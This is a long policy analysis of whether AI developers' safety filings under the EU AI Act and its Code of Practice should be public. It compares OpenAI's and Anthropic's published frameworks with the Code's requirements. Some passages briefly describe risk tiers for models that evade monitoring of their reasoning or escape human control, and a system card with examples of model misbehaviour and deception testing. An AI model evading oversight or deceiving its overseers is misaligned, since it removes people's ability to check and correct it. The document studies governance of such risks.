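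An applicant could still reasonably argue against a presumption of confidentiality. The courts accepted such presumptions mainly for the files of particular cases, whereas developers send in Model Reports routinely, whether or not the AI Office suspects a problem. In the X dispute, the Commission answered that a risk report becomes part of the platform's case file as soon as it arrives. If that is enough to justify a presumption, the Commission would almost never have to assess a supervised company's submissions individually. Even with this argument, a request for a whole Model Report would probably fail at the first stage. A request for part of a Framework might have a better chance, because the Framework may overlap with safety policies the company has already published.

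### The case for secrecy

The Code's drafters were worried about helping attackers. Measure 10.2 lets companies remove from their public summaries anything that would make their safeguards less effective. A full Model Report, which covers the safeguards' limitations and includes sample answers to dangerous questions, would be very useful to someone trying to misuse or steal the model.

This is a good reason to redact a report, but not to withhold all of it. The drafters asked for summaries, so they evidently thought some of the content was safe to publish. The Code's principles, as reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also provide for developers to share risk information with others under "proportionate protection of sensitive information". But redaction may not remove all the risk, because an attacker could learn from even a bare list of tests what a company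 had failed to check.

The second concern is trade secrets. In the X dispute, the Commission argued that a risk report may reveal how a company is organised, how its business works and how it plans to address potential risks. Disclosure could harm AI developers more, because a competitor could learn a lot from the training details and development plans in their Model Reports.

The Ombudsman replied that risk reports are unlikely to be commercially sensitive throughout, and that the access law requires the Commission to separate the sensitive parts from the rest. The Commission said it could not possibly make that judgement about X's report. But two months after the Ombudsman's decision, it adopted a very similar procedure in its July 2026 regulation on AI Act proceedings. The Commission can now require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted version and describe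 what it removed. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. The procedure applies only once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, but it suggests the Commission could assess a Model Report if it had to.

The argument that disclosure would make companies less candid is harder to answer. The Commission said that releasing X's report would damage trust between it and the platforms and make companies reluctant to cooperate. The European Ombudsman thought this unlikely, because the law requires platforms to cooperate and the Commission can fine them if they don't.

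That answer is less convincing for AI developers. They face fines too, but Article 55 is much vaguer than the Code, and a signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time. The most useful parts of a Model Report may also be things the AI Office would not know to ask for, such as an odd result in training or a doubt about whether a test measured the danger. If a company's lawyers expected the public to read the report, they would probably want to cut those passages first. Nobody seems to have measured how much less candid the reports would be if they were published, so this is only a plausible prediction.

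In *Recital 167*, published on the European Commission's website, the lawmakers wrote that confidentiality under Article 78 is meant to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" among EU and national authorities. The recital lists trade secrets and security among the interests to protect, but does not mention encouraging companies to be frank.

### The case against secrecy

The main objection to confidentiality is that it can hide mistakes by both the developer and the AI Office. A developer could set a lenient standard for acceptable risk, and the AI Office could fail to notice or decide not to object. Outsiders would know only that the model was still on sale, which would also be true if the developer had done excellent work and the AI Office had checked it carefully.

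The journalist in the X case similarly complained that a presumption of secrecy meant that nearly all the Commission's dealings with the largest technology companies "could vanish behind the veil of non-disclosure". The Ombudsman agreed that the public has an interest in timely information about the risks of large platforms, so that people can decide whether to use them and debate whether the law should change. She said this interest is growing, partly because AI is developing so fast. The Commission had called it a private interest, like that of someone defending themselves in court. That is hard to accept for online platforms, and even harder for AI models whose developers have to assess whether the models could help cause mass casualties.

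The Commission also argued that the public interest is better served if it can finish its investigation undisturbed. The X case gives this some support. The Commission based its decision to open the investigation partly on a report that outsiders could not read, so a regulator can evidently make good use of a secret filing. But outsiders could not tell whether the Commission had missed anything in the report or been too lenient with other companies.

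Supporters of secrecy can also point out that the AI Office is not the only reader, but the other readers check the developers much more than they check the Office. Independent evaluators normally test the model, but they do not assess how well the Office reads the filings. Members of the Scientific Panel can ask for information, but they can get it from a developer only if the Commission agrees to request it.

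Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues instead that Article 78 favours companies over regulators, because authorities can disclose information only when this is "strictly necessary", while a company can often block access merely by claiming confidentiality. The first claim misreads Article 78, which uses "strictly necessary" to limit the data that authorities may request, not what they may disclose. Signatories also have to send unredacted documents to the AI Office without being asked, so a claim of confidentiality does not stop the regulator from reading them. The criticism better describes the public's position, since a company's objection alone could persuade a cautious official to refuse access.

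The request *X's DSA risk assessment*, posted on a public website for EU access requests, compares such reports to restaurant hygiene inspections, whose results the public expects to see. But hygiene inspections are done by the authorities, whereas a Model Report is a company's assessment of its own product. The nearest equivalent to a hygiene report would be the AI Office's conclusions about the Model Report. Publishing those would reveal fewer trade secrets and show the public how well the AI Office was doing its job.

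### Two EU systems that publish company filings

The EU publishes similar documents for online platforms and medicines, with redactions, so secrecy is probably not necessary for this kind of supervision.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish their risk assessments and independent auditors' reports within three months of receiving the audit report. Platforms may remove confidential information and anything that would create serious security weaknesses, threaten public security or harm users, but they must give the Commission the full versions and explain what they removed.

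Publishing redacted reports is slow. X published its first report on 27 November 2024, the last day allowed and more than 14 months after filing it. Platforms can publish earlier, and several later did so before their second audits were complete. The journalist complained that X had redacted key parts of its report. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it monitors such redactions and the platforms' reasons for them, but it had not contested X's. The Ombudsman noted that the Commission had not shared its assessment, so nobody could review it. Readers of redacted reports therefore still have to trust the regulator to check what the company took out.

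The comparison is imperfect in other ways. Platforms write their risk reports knowing that a version will become public, so no one can tell from those reports what they would have disclosed in confidence. A weakness in a platform's moderation can do serious harm, but it will rarely help anyone build a weapon. Users and outside researchers can also see many of a platform's failings for themselves and compare them with the published report. They would find it much harder to check whether an AI developer had properly tested a model's knowledge of biology.

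Medicines are a harder test of the case for secrecy, because drug companies also have valuable research to protect. Under a policy adopted in 2014, the European Medicines Agency publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they seek approval for a drug, which describe how they ran their trials and what they found. The agency began publishing the reports in October 2016, aiming to release them within 60 days of the Commission's decision on the drug. Companies can propose redactions to protect commercially confidential information, but the agency decides whether to accept them. It also requires companies to anonymise patients' data. Publication takes a lot of work, and the agency suspended most of it in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. Publication resumed in stages from 2023.

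The Court of Justice supported this openness in *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (2020). A drug company had tried to stop the agency from releasing a clinical study report under Regulation 1049/2001, arguing that a general presumption of confidentiality covered the whole report. The Court ruled that the agency could examine the document and release most of it. An EU institution may rely on a presumption of confidentiality where one exists, but does not have to. The Commission could therefore choose to assess Model Reports individually even if a court accepted that it was entitled to refuse them as a category.

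Clinical reports, however, are safer to publish than AI developers' safety documents. A drug works just as well after its trial results are published, while a safeguard on an AI model may stop working once attackers know how it operates. Drug companies also have patents and a period during which competitors cannot use their trial data to get a copy approved. AI developers have less protection of this kind for their training methods and rely more on keeping them secret.

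The timing also differs. The medicines agency publishes after a formal decision to approve or reject a drug, when regulators have finished their main assessment. The AI Office does not approve models before release, so there is no equivalent moment to publish a Model Report, and the developer may update the report several times while the model is in use. Publishing only after the developer withdraws the model would reduce the risk to its safeguards, but companies often reuse safeguards in the next model. The public would also get the report too late to use it when deciding whether to trust the withdrawn model.

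## What signatories have filed and published

The Code asks companies to publish shortened versions of their Frameworks and Model Reports under certain conditions. These summaries, and statements by companies and officials, are the main evidence of what the AI Office has received.

### When a company has to publish a summary

Measure 10.2 of the *Code of Practice* requires a signatory to publish a summary of its Framework and its Model Reports, and of any updates, "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks" (Zacherl, 2025, unofficial online copy).

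The Code gives no examples of when publication would be necessary. One plausible case is a company that builds a product on someone else's model and needs to know which safeguards to keep in place. Another is a developer whose tests have a flaw that outside researchers could spot. The text of the measure does not settle how broadly to read "necessary". If it is enough that some outsider could use the information, companies would nearly always have to publish. Publication would rarely be necessary if the developer's own risk assessment and the AI Office's access to the full documents are considered sufficient.

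The Code doesn't specify who decides whether a document must be published. In practice the signatory has to decide first, because it knows what is in the documents and the public does not. The AI Office could later disagree. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, and to show them to the AI Office on request. A decision not to publish would probably count as one, so the Office could ask a company for its reasons.

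A Model Report summary must describe, at a high level, the risk assessment results and the safety and security measures in place. The Code sets no minimum content for a Framework summary. In both cases, companies can remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would make their safeguards less effective. Measure 10.2 does not require them to mark what they have removed, publish by a particular date, or label the document as a summary.

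A signatory need not summarize the Model Report for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer, or its Framework if all its models qualify. The Framework exemption could fit a smaller developer but would not help a company at the frontier for long. The reference model can predate the Code, and it can come from another company, provided the signatory has everything it would need to assess the model itself, including the model's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer might therefore qualify if all its models were weaker than an older, freely downloadable model whose maker had disclosed enough about it.

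A missing summary does not prove a breach. The company may have concluded that publication was unnecessary, or it may have put the same information in a system card, a document that many developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. If the model was released before the duties began, the company has until August 2027 to comply. Even if none of these reasons applies, the company would have fallen short only of the Code, because the Act does not require publication.

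A published summary is also weak evidence that a company filed on time, because it could publish the summary and still send the original late. Outsiders can't work out the number of Model Reports by counting new models either. Commitment 7 lets a signatory cover several models in one report if its work on one can't be understood without reference to the others, and lets it refer to documents the AI Office already has.

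### What officials have confirmed

The European Commission's page on the Code does not list the documents signatories have sent, and neither the Act nor the Code seems to require a public list of filings. The Commission has also not published the Article 52(6) list of systemic-risk models, which would at least show which models should have a report.

The most useful official statement is still the Commission's general one that most of the relevant providers are implementing the Code. One of a signatory's first duties is to send the AI Office a Framework, so the Office has very probably received several. But the Commission could also have counted companies that were still working towards full compliance, especially in the first year, when the AI Office had promised to be lenient. No official appears to have publicly confirmed that a particular company sent a particular document.

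### OpenAI

The clearest example of a public summary is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company announced on 28 May 2026, almost ten months after the duties began (OpenAI, 2026). It explains how OpenAI's safety and security practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The document is both the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires of large developers and, in the company's words, the "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code.

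OpenAI's summary implies that the company has a longer Framework of the kind the Code requires. OpenAI does not give the date of that Framework or say that it sent a copy to the AI Office. If OpenAI kept to the Code's timetable, the AI Office had the Framework long before May 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5, which almost certainly counts as a systemic-risk model, on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. Under the Code, a Framework should be ready two weeks before such a release, which here would have been before the duties applied. The Commission's promise of leniency would have covered a delay, but probably not one of many months.

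There is no clear sign of an earlier public version. OpenAI presented the May document as new. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) compares companies' safety policies with the Code's measures, and for OpenAI it lists the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's voluntary safety policy. However, California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, so OpenAI presumably relied on some other document there for the first five months, and an earlier version written only for California may exist.

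The May document came out nine weeks before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The timing may be a coincidence, but a company preparing for enforcement would have had good reason to publish by then. Two days before the powers took effect, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described how the company had strengthened its approach in line with the EU rules. OpenAI cited its two frameworks, its use of outside testers and its system cards, but did not mention sending any document to the AI Office. This is only weak evidence that it sent none, because companies rarely publicise their dealings with a regulator.

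The position is less clear for Model Reports. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's help page on the *EU AI Act* directs readers to the May framework and to a website with its system cards. OpenAI also links there to summaries of its training data and identifies them as published under Article 53(1)(d), which requires them. It does not connect its system cards to Model Reports in the same way there or in its July post. A system card could still meet Measure 10.2 if it described the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, as these cards usually do.

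Outsiders can establish little even about a recent model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company released it on 3 September 2026 with a warning about its cyber capabilities, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. If European customers could use it that day, its Model Report was due the same day, or by 24 September if the AI Office accepted a delay. OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that the model posed no greater risk of cyberattacks than its predecessors. But OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether or when it sent a report.

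### Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a lot about the safety of its models, but has been less explicit than OpenAI about which documents are for the EU. When it announced that it intended to sign the Code, Anthropic wrote that the Code's Frameworks would build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy it first adopted in 2023. Anthropic (2025) described that policy again in an overview of its voluntary commitments dated 28 August 2025, less than four weeks after the duties began. It added that it publishes a system card or similar document with each new family of models.

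Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is a more likely candidate for a public summary. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced it on 19 December, four and a half months after the EU duties began and two weeks before the Californian law took effect. Anthropic wrote that the framework would serve as its compliance framework for that law "and other regulatory requirements". These could easily include the Code, but Anthropic did not name it. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, a later page, describes the framework in almost the same words and does not name the Code either.

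In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic says it uses separate documents where legal requirements go beyond the policy or differ from it. This makes it more likely that the compliance framework is also meant for Europe. The framework is the obvious place for the EU's requirements, unless Anthropic wrote another document for the AI Office alone.

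There is also a reason to doubt it. In the December announcement, Anthropic listed the risks that the compliance framework covers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage or loss of control involving AI. The list omits harmful manipulation, which every signatory has to assess. If the compliance framework omits it too, Anthropic would need to have covered it elsewhere to meet the Code. The framework could still serve as a summary, since the Code does not specify what a summary of a Framework must contain.

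Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is now a poor match for the Code. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. That is hard to reconcile with Commitment 4, which has no written exception for competitive pressure. Anthropic may have written acceptance criteria for the AI Office that are stricter than its public policy, but nobody outside the company and the AI Office can check.

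Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which resemble the Code's Model Reports in several ways. In a Risk Report, Anthropic explains how its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and its safeguards fit together, and assesses the overall risk. It publishes the reports with redactions, for example to protect details of its training methods, and aims to have independent outsiders review them. Together, the published reports and the system cards may well exceed what Measure 10.2 requires.

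Anthropic's Risk Reports differ from its Model Reports in scope and purpose, not just in what they leave out. A Risk Report covers the company's models as of the publication date, while a Model Report normally covers one model at its release. Anthropic also uses Risk Reports to consider whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks, whereas a Model Report applies the criteria in the Framework. Someone who had read only the Risk Report could therefore misjudge the argument Anthropic made to the AI Office.

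Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly that it sent the AI Office a Framework or a Model Report. A Commission spokesman has confirmed that the Commission and Anthropic discussed the company's models, but not that the Commission received either document.

### Google, xAI and the other signatories

The Future of Life Institute's comparison includes policies from two more signatories. xAI's Risk Management Framework is dated 20 August 2025, 18 days after the duties began. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, about a month later. Either document could serve as a summary of a Framework.

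The dates suggest that the Code may have prompted these policies, particularly xAI's, as xAI had signed only the safety chapter. But developers had other reasons to publish such policies, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that many made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A company can evidently publish a safety policy without intending to follow the Code. The Future of Life Institute lists version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, dated 14 July 2025, four days before Meta announced that it would not sign the Code.

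Microsoft and Amazon each published a policy on the safety of advanced models in February 2025, five months before the final Code came out. These first versions therefore cannot be summaries of a finished EU Framework, though either company could have based its Framework on its existing policy.

Mistral AI is harder to assess because it may not have a systemic-risk model. If its models are less capable than those of the American companies, it may also be able to use the exemption for similarly safe models. Its last place on safety in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is not evidence that it failed to send its documents.

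The table grades the evidence for each company. "Officially confirmed" means the Commission or one of its officials stated the claim publicly. "Inferred" means the claim fits the public evidence, but no cited statement confirms it.

| Company | Claim | Date | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | It has a Framework and has published a summary of it | 28 May 2026, almost ten months after the duties began | Stated by the company |
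| OpenAI | It sent the AI Office its Framework and Model Reports | Unknown | Inferred |
| OpenAI | Its system cards serve as summaries of Model Reports | With major releases | Inferred |
| Anthropic | Its compliance framework serves California's law and "other regulatory requirements" | 19 December 2025, four and a half months after | Stated by the company |
| Anthropic | The same document summarises its EU Framework | 19 December 2025 | Inferred |
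| Anthropic | It sent the AI Office its Framework and Model Reports | Unknown | Inferred |
| Anthropic | Its system cards or Risk Reports serve as summaries of Model Reports | System cards since before the duties began, Risk Reports under a policy of February 2026 | Inferred |
| Anthropic | It discussed its models with the Commission | April 2026 | Officially confirmed |
| Google | It sent a Framework, and its Frontier Safety Framework serves as a summary | Version 3.0: 22 September 2025, seven weeks after | Inferred |
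| xAI | It sent a Framework, and its Risk Management Framework serves as a summary | 20 August 2025, 18 days after | Inferred |
| Microsoft and Amazon | They sent Frameworks that build on their public policies | First policies: February 2025, six months before | Inferred |
| Mistral AI | It signed the whole Code | On the Commission's list in September 2026 | Officially confirmed |
| Mistral AI | It sent a Framework, if it has a systemic-risk model | Unknown | Inferred |

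Each of these entries has at least one source other than press reports. Journalists have written much more about whether EU authorities could test the models than about the documents, and most of that coverage was about one Anthropic model.

### Claude Mythos and the timing of a Model Report

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as better than most humans at finding security vulnerabilities. Because of the risk of cyberattacks, it gave access only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. These were 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model, while Germany's cybersecurity agency had talks with Anthropic but no direct access.

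The Commission at first did not say whether its regular dialogue with Anthropic under the Code covered Mythos. On 17 April, Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) reported that the Commission was talking to Anthropic about its models, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that Anthropic had committed to the Code and that this obliged it to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

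Regnier was describing a duty to deal with risks, which is separate from the duty to report on them. A Model Report is due only when a model is released in the EU, so in April Anthropic could have been required to assess the risks of Mythos but not yet to report on them to the AI Office.

Several commentators thought the Act's main duties did not yet apply to Anthropic's Mythos. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told POLITICO that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* suggests that a closed research preview may have kept Mythos outside the Act. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research, testing and development before release.

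CMS was less sure what would happen if someone used a model blocked in the EU to attack computers there, because the Act also covers AI systems whose output people use in the EU. But the Act treats AI systems separately from the models inside them, so that provision would be an odd basis for demanding a Model Report.

A developer's use of its own model could also make a Model Report due. Under the Commission's guidelines, as The Decoder describes them, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of people there. Anthropic sells its Claude models in Europe. If it could not have provided that service without using Mythos internally, a Model Report might have been due even though no customer in Europe could use Mythos. No public evidence shows that Anthropic depended on Mythos to that extent.

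Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, argues that the Act applies from the first stage of training if the developer plans to release the model in the EU. He relies on a recital stating that systemic risks can arise at any point in a model's life. This is a good argument for the AI Office to ask questions early, but it depends on whether Anthropic planned to release Mythos in the EU, and it does not change the deadline for the Model Report.

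The case for a report became stronger as more organisations got access. By July, Project Glasswing had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (White, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*). If any of the new participants was in the EU, it would have been harder for Anthropic to argue that it had not made the model available there, though it could still have said that a restricted preview was part of testing.

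The AI Office may also have learned about Mythos from Model Reports on other models, because these reports cover the developer's plans for the next six months. If Anthropic was filing reports on the Claude models it already sold in Europe, one of those reports could have described a coming jump in cyber capabilities.

Public comments by Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, are consistent with this but do not establish it. She told a European Parliament hearing on 6 May that the Office had held discussions with Anthropic but had not obtained access to Mythos (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). She also said that the Office's analysis had found significant capabilities. Without access, the Office must have based that analysis on other sources, such as published test results, conversations with Anthropic or a confidential filing.

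Sioli added that she hoped Anthropic would take every precaution to meet its commitments under the Code before any release of Mythos to the general public. This suggests she, too, saw release as the point when the Code's requirements would matter most. Regnier said that once the enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got any access it needed.

By then Anthropic was already making arrangements with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In June it agreed in principle to give ENISA access, but the American government temporarily required it to block foreign nationals from its most powerful models. On 1 July, the Commission confirmed that ENISA still had no access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the Mythos preview. It got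 access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

Access for ENISA does not show whether Anthropic filed a Model Report, because ENISA is separate from the AI Office and a developer can let an agency test a model without placing it on the market. The Commission has spoken publicly about access to Mythos several times but does not appear to have said whether it received a report on the model.

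Farrell proposes that the EU require developers to get authorisation before releasing a systemic-risk model. This would give the AI Office time to read the safety documents before people could use the model. But it might not have helped with Mythos in April, because a developer that kept its model out of Europe would have had no reason to apply.

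## OpenAI's public summary compared with the Code's requirements

OpenAI identifies its Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May 2026 as the summary of its EU Framework, so the document is the best public test of how much such a summary reveals. OpenAI says the 20-page document applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, its older voluntary policy, to specific legal duties.

No later version appears to be public. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a record of changes to companies' online policies, lists only formatting changes to the announcement page on 10 September. OpenAI promised to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update, so the May text is probably still current.

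The table compares OpenAI's public summary with what the Code requires in the full Framework. The Code sets no minimum content for a Framework summary, so a gap in the summary is not in itself a breach.

| What the full Framework must contain | What OpenAI discloses in the summary | What a reader still cannot tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A general description of how the company assesses and reduces risk | Tests before release, monitoring afterwards and an incident response plan; the process covers released models and "in some cases" internal ones | Which internal uses OpenAI assesses |
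| Measurable risk tiers | Three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation | Which test scores mark each tier |
| Criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin | OpenAI weighs the remaining risk against its safeguards and assumes a model has reached a tier if it cannot rule that out | How much risk OpenAI accepts, how large the margin is, and how it judges the four risks together |
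| Safeguards needed at each tier | General lists of safety and security measures, which OpenAI adapts to the model | Which measures a model needs at Tier 2 or Tier 3 |
| Estimates of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | None | When OpenAI expects more dangerous models |
| Trigger points for lighter tests, with reasons | The release of an updated model, or reason to believe its risks have changed | Whether any trigger applies during training, and why OpenAI chose these two |
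| Whether and how outsiders influence the decision to proceed | OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts | Whether it ever has to, and how much the advice counts |
| Who is responsible for what | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees risk for EU purposes | Who manages and monitors the risks, and whether the board can stop a release |
| How the company updates the Framework | OpenAI's legal team runs the process, with a review at least every 12 months | What the reviews have found |

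### The three tier scales

The tiers are the most informative part of the summary. The lowest covers help that a determined person could find elsewhere, and the highest covers abilities that few or no humans have.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | Matches public resources, or gives real technical help with known kinds of attack | Lets small organisations scale up attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
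| CBRN | Adds little to a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, prompted situations | Works at roughly expert level on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control |

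These descriptions rely on words such as "substantial" and "meaningful", which leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI says it decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. It then makes a "holistic judgment" that also draws on evidence such as experts' attempts to misuse the model. The summary does not include the scores. OpenAI's approach may be sensible when the tests are poor, but an outsider can't check whether the company has applied it consistently.

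Above Tier 1, the CBRN scale covers only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that much of the knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon is classified and that the materials are hard to obtain. That is a good reason to give nuclear weapons a lower priority, but the Code still requires signatories to assess nuclear and radiological risks. Samwald and colleagues also list indirect tests that stand in for classified material as a possible method. OpenAI plans to do more research and talk with national security experts, but it doesn't say whether it uses such tests now.

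OpenAI describes the loss of control tiers as "exploratory", except for the risks of AI improving itself.

### The top cyber tier

On 3 September 2026, 14 weeks after publishing the summary, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the Preparedness Framework. The summary defines Tier 3, its highest tier, in almost the same words as OpenAI defines that level, so Astra is almost certainly in Tier 3.

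The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, and the three cyber tiers published in May no longer meet that requirement. OpenAI may have added a fourth to its confidential Framework, which its promise to publish a changelog does not cover. If it has not, its Framework falls short of the Code on cyber risk, where its newest models have advanced most visibly.

Astra's release also shows how useful the missing timelines could have been. Under the Code, OpenAI's confidential Framework should have included an estimate of when its models would exceed the highest cyber tier they had reached by May, but the public summary gave readers no such warning. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to leave the estimate out of the summary, since competitors could use it to infer how fast its research was moving.

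### Harmful manipulation

The summary has a heading for harmful manipulation but no tier table under it. OpenAI writes that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk, and that it estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks. The Code requires both measurable tiers and an estimate for manipulation.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better against manipulation than testing before release. This is plausible for influence operations, because their effects depend on how many people they reach and how those people respond, which tests can't easily reproduce. But monitoring can't show before release whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one. The Code requires both capability-based tiers and monitoring after release, so a developer can't substitute one for the other.

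OpenAI does refer to "this risk tier" under the heading, so it may have a draft tier that it chose not to publish.

### Safety margins and safeguards

The summary contains one clear rule about safety margins: if OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. OpenAI also treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and prompts may bring out more.

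For example, the system card reports that Astra scored 63% on a biology test of 60 unpublished questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the expert score of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But Astra had refused to answer many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of four such tests, and OpenAI applied the stricter "High" safeguards as a precaution.

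The Code requires the margin to allow for safeguards that fail or that users get around, but the margin need not be numerical. OpenAI's summary gives no comparable rule for failed or circumvented safeguards.

Readers can partly work out the safeguards for each tier from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose High and Critical levels for biology closely match Tiers 2 and 3 in the summary. Under that policy, OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. The confidential Framework probably follows the same pattern, but it should also describe the safeguards themselves.

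OpenAI lists security measures under nearly the same headings as the Code's appendix: protection of unreleased models, control of access to them, insider threats and outside checks. Its summary is less specific, however. The Code expects at least 256-bit encryption and a check at least every six months on who has access, while OpenAI mentions encryption and "regular review". OpenAI also does not say which attackers it expects to keep out, but this omission matters less because the Code requires the developer to explain this in the Model Report.

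### Outside experts and the Irish board

OpenAI writes that it "may" consult outside experts, including independent evaluators, whereas the Code normally requires independent testing for a model like Astra. In practice, OpenAI did more for Astra than its wording suggests, using at least three outside testers: the UK's AI Security Institute; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Gray Swan, which specialises in attacks on AI systems.

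OpenAI's subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited is the official provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. The subsidiary's board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". OpenAI does not name the directors in the summary or explain what power they have over a launch. The board would be a much weaker check if it could only review decisions made in California than if it could keep a model off the European market.

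For the other responsibilities the Code names, OpenAI's summary mentions legal and compliance reviews but otherwise refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, under which an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards. The arrangement the Code presumes to be sufficient includes a senior executive who monitors risk and is not responsible for research or products. The summary does not show whether OpenAI has such an executive.

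### Model Reports and California's Transparency Reports

According to the summary, OpenAI documents its risk assessments for each covered model in a Safety and Security Model Report, "referred to as 'Transparency Reports'" under California's law. OpenAI says it also publishes details in system cards or other reports when a model launches.

This shows that OpenAI's policy is to write a Model Report for every covered model, but not that the company gives California and the AI Office the same text. The two laws could require similar documents with different contents, and OpenAI could keep a short version for the public and a longer one for the AI Office. The word "also" suggests that OpenAI regards the system card as a separate document.

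Measure 7.7 of the Code lets developers deliver a Model Report through a publicly accessible link. But a public report would still have to contain everything the Code requires, including the company's development plans for the next six months, and OpenAI is unlikely to publish all of this. In this part of the summary, OpenAI does not mention the AI Office or say when it delivers its reports.

OpenAI's account of the six-month review is looser than the Code, which requires an updated report unless an exception applies. OpenAI commits to "determine whether to update" the report every six months and lists three cases in which it will not consider an update necessary. They resemble the Code's exceptions but differ in ways that could matter:

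- **No change in the model.** OpenAI's exception applies if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code's exception requires that its capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, and does not include the word "materially".
- **A successor is coming.** OpenAI's exception applies if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Under the Code, the developer must actually be going to place that model on the EU market within the month.
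- **The model is similarly safe or safer.** OpenAI cites the Code's own test but leaves out that the model has to pass it for every risk the developer has identified.

The first difference matters most. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's system card. If dots gave Astra new tools without making it more capable, OpenAI's exception could apply when the Code's did not. The company would still have to update the report if the change materially undermined its case for the model's safety, and the summary includes a similar rule. The confidential Framework's wording may also be closer to the Code's.

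### The system card for GPT-6 Astra

A system card can show which parts of a Model Report OpenAI is willing to publish. The table compares Astra's card with the parts the Code requires. "At least in part" means that the card contains relevant material that would not meet the whole requirement on its own.

| Required part of a Model Report | Relevant material in the card | Covered? |
| --- | --- | --- |
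| Description of the model and its training | Short account of the data and of training the model to reason | At least in part |
| How the developer intends the model to behave | References to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for its models | At least in part |
| How people use the model, including in AI development | Use as a coding agent inside OpenAI, with restrictions | At least in part |
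| Why the risks are acceptable | Better behaviour than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger safeguards | At least in part |
| When that justification would no longer hold | A commitment not to let monitoring get worse beyond an unstated limit | At least in part |
| Test results and methods | Detailed results, often compared with earlier models and sometimes with human experts | Yes, for many tests |
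| Random samples from each relevant test | Examples of the model's reasoning and misbehaviour, some of them labelled as illustrations | Unclear |
| Risks with and without safeguards | Some tests run both ways | At least in part |
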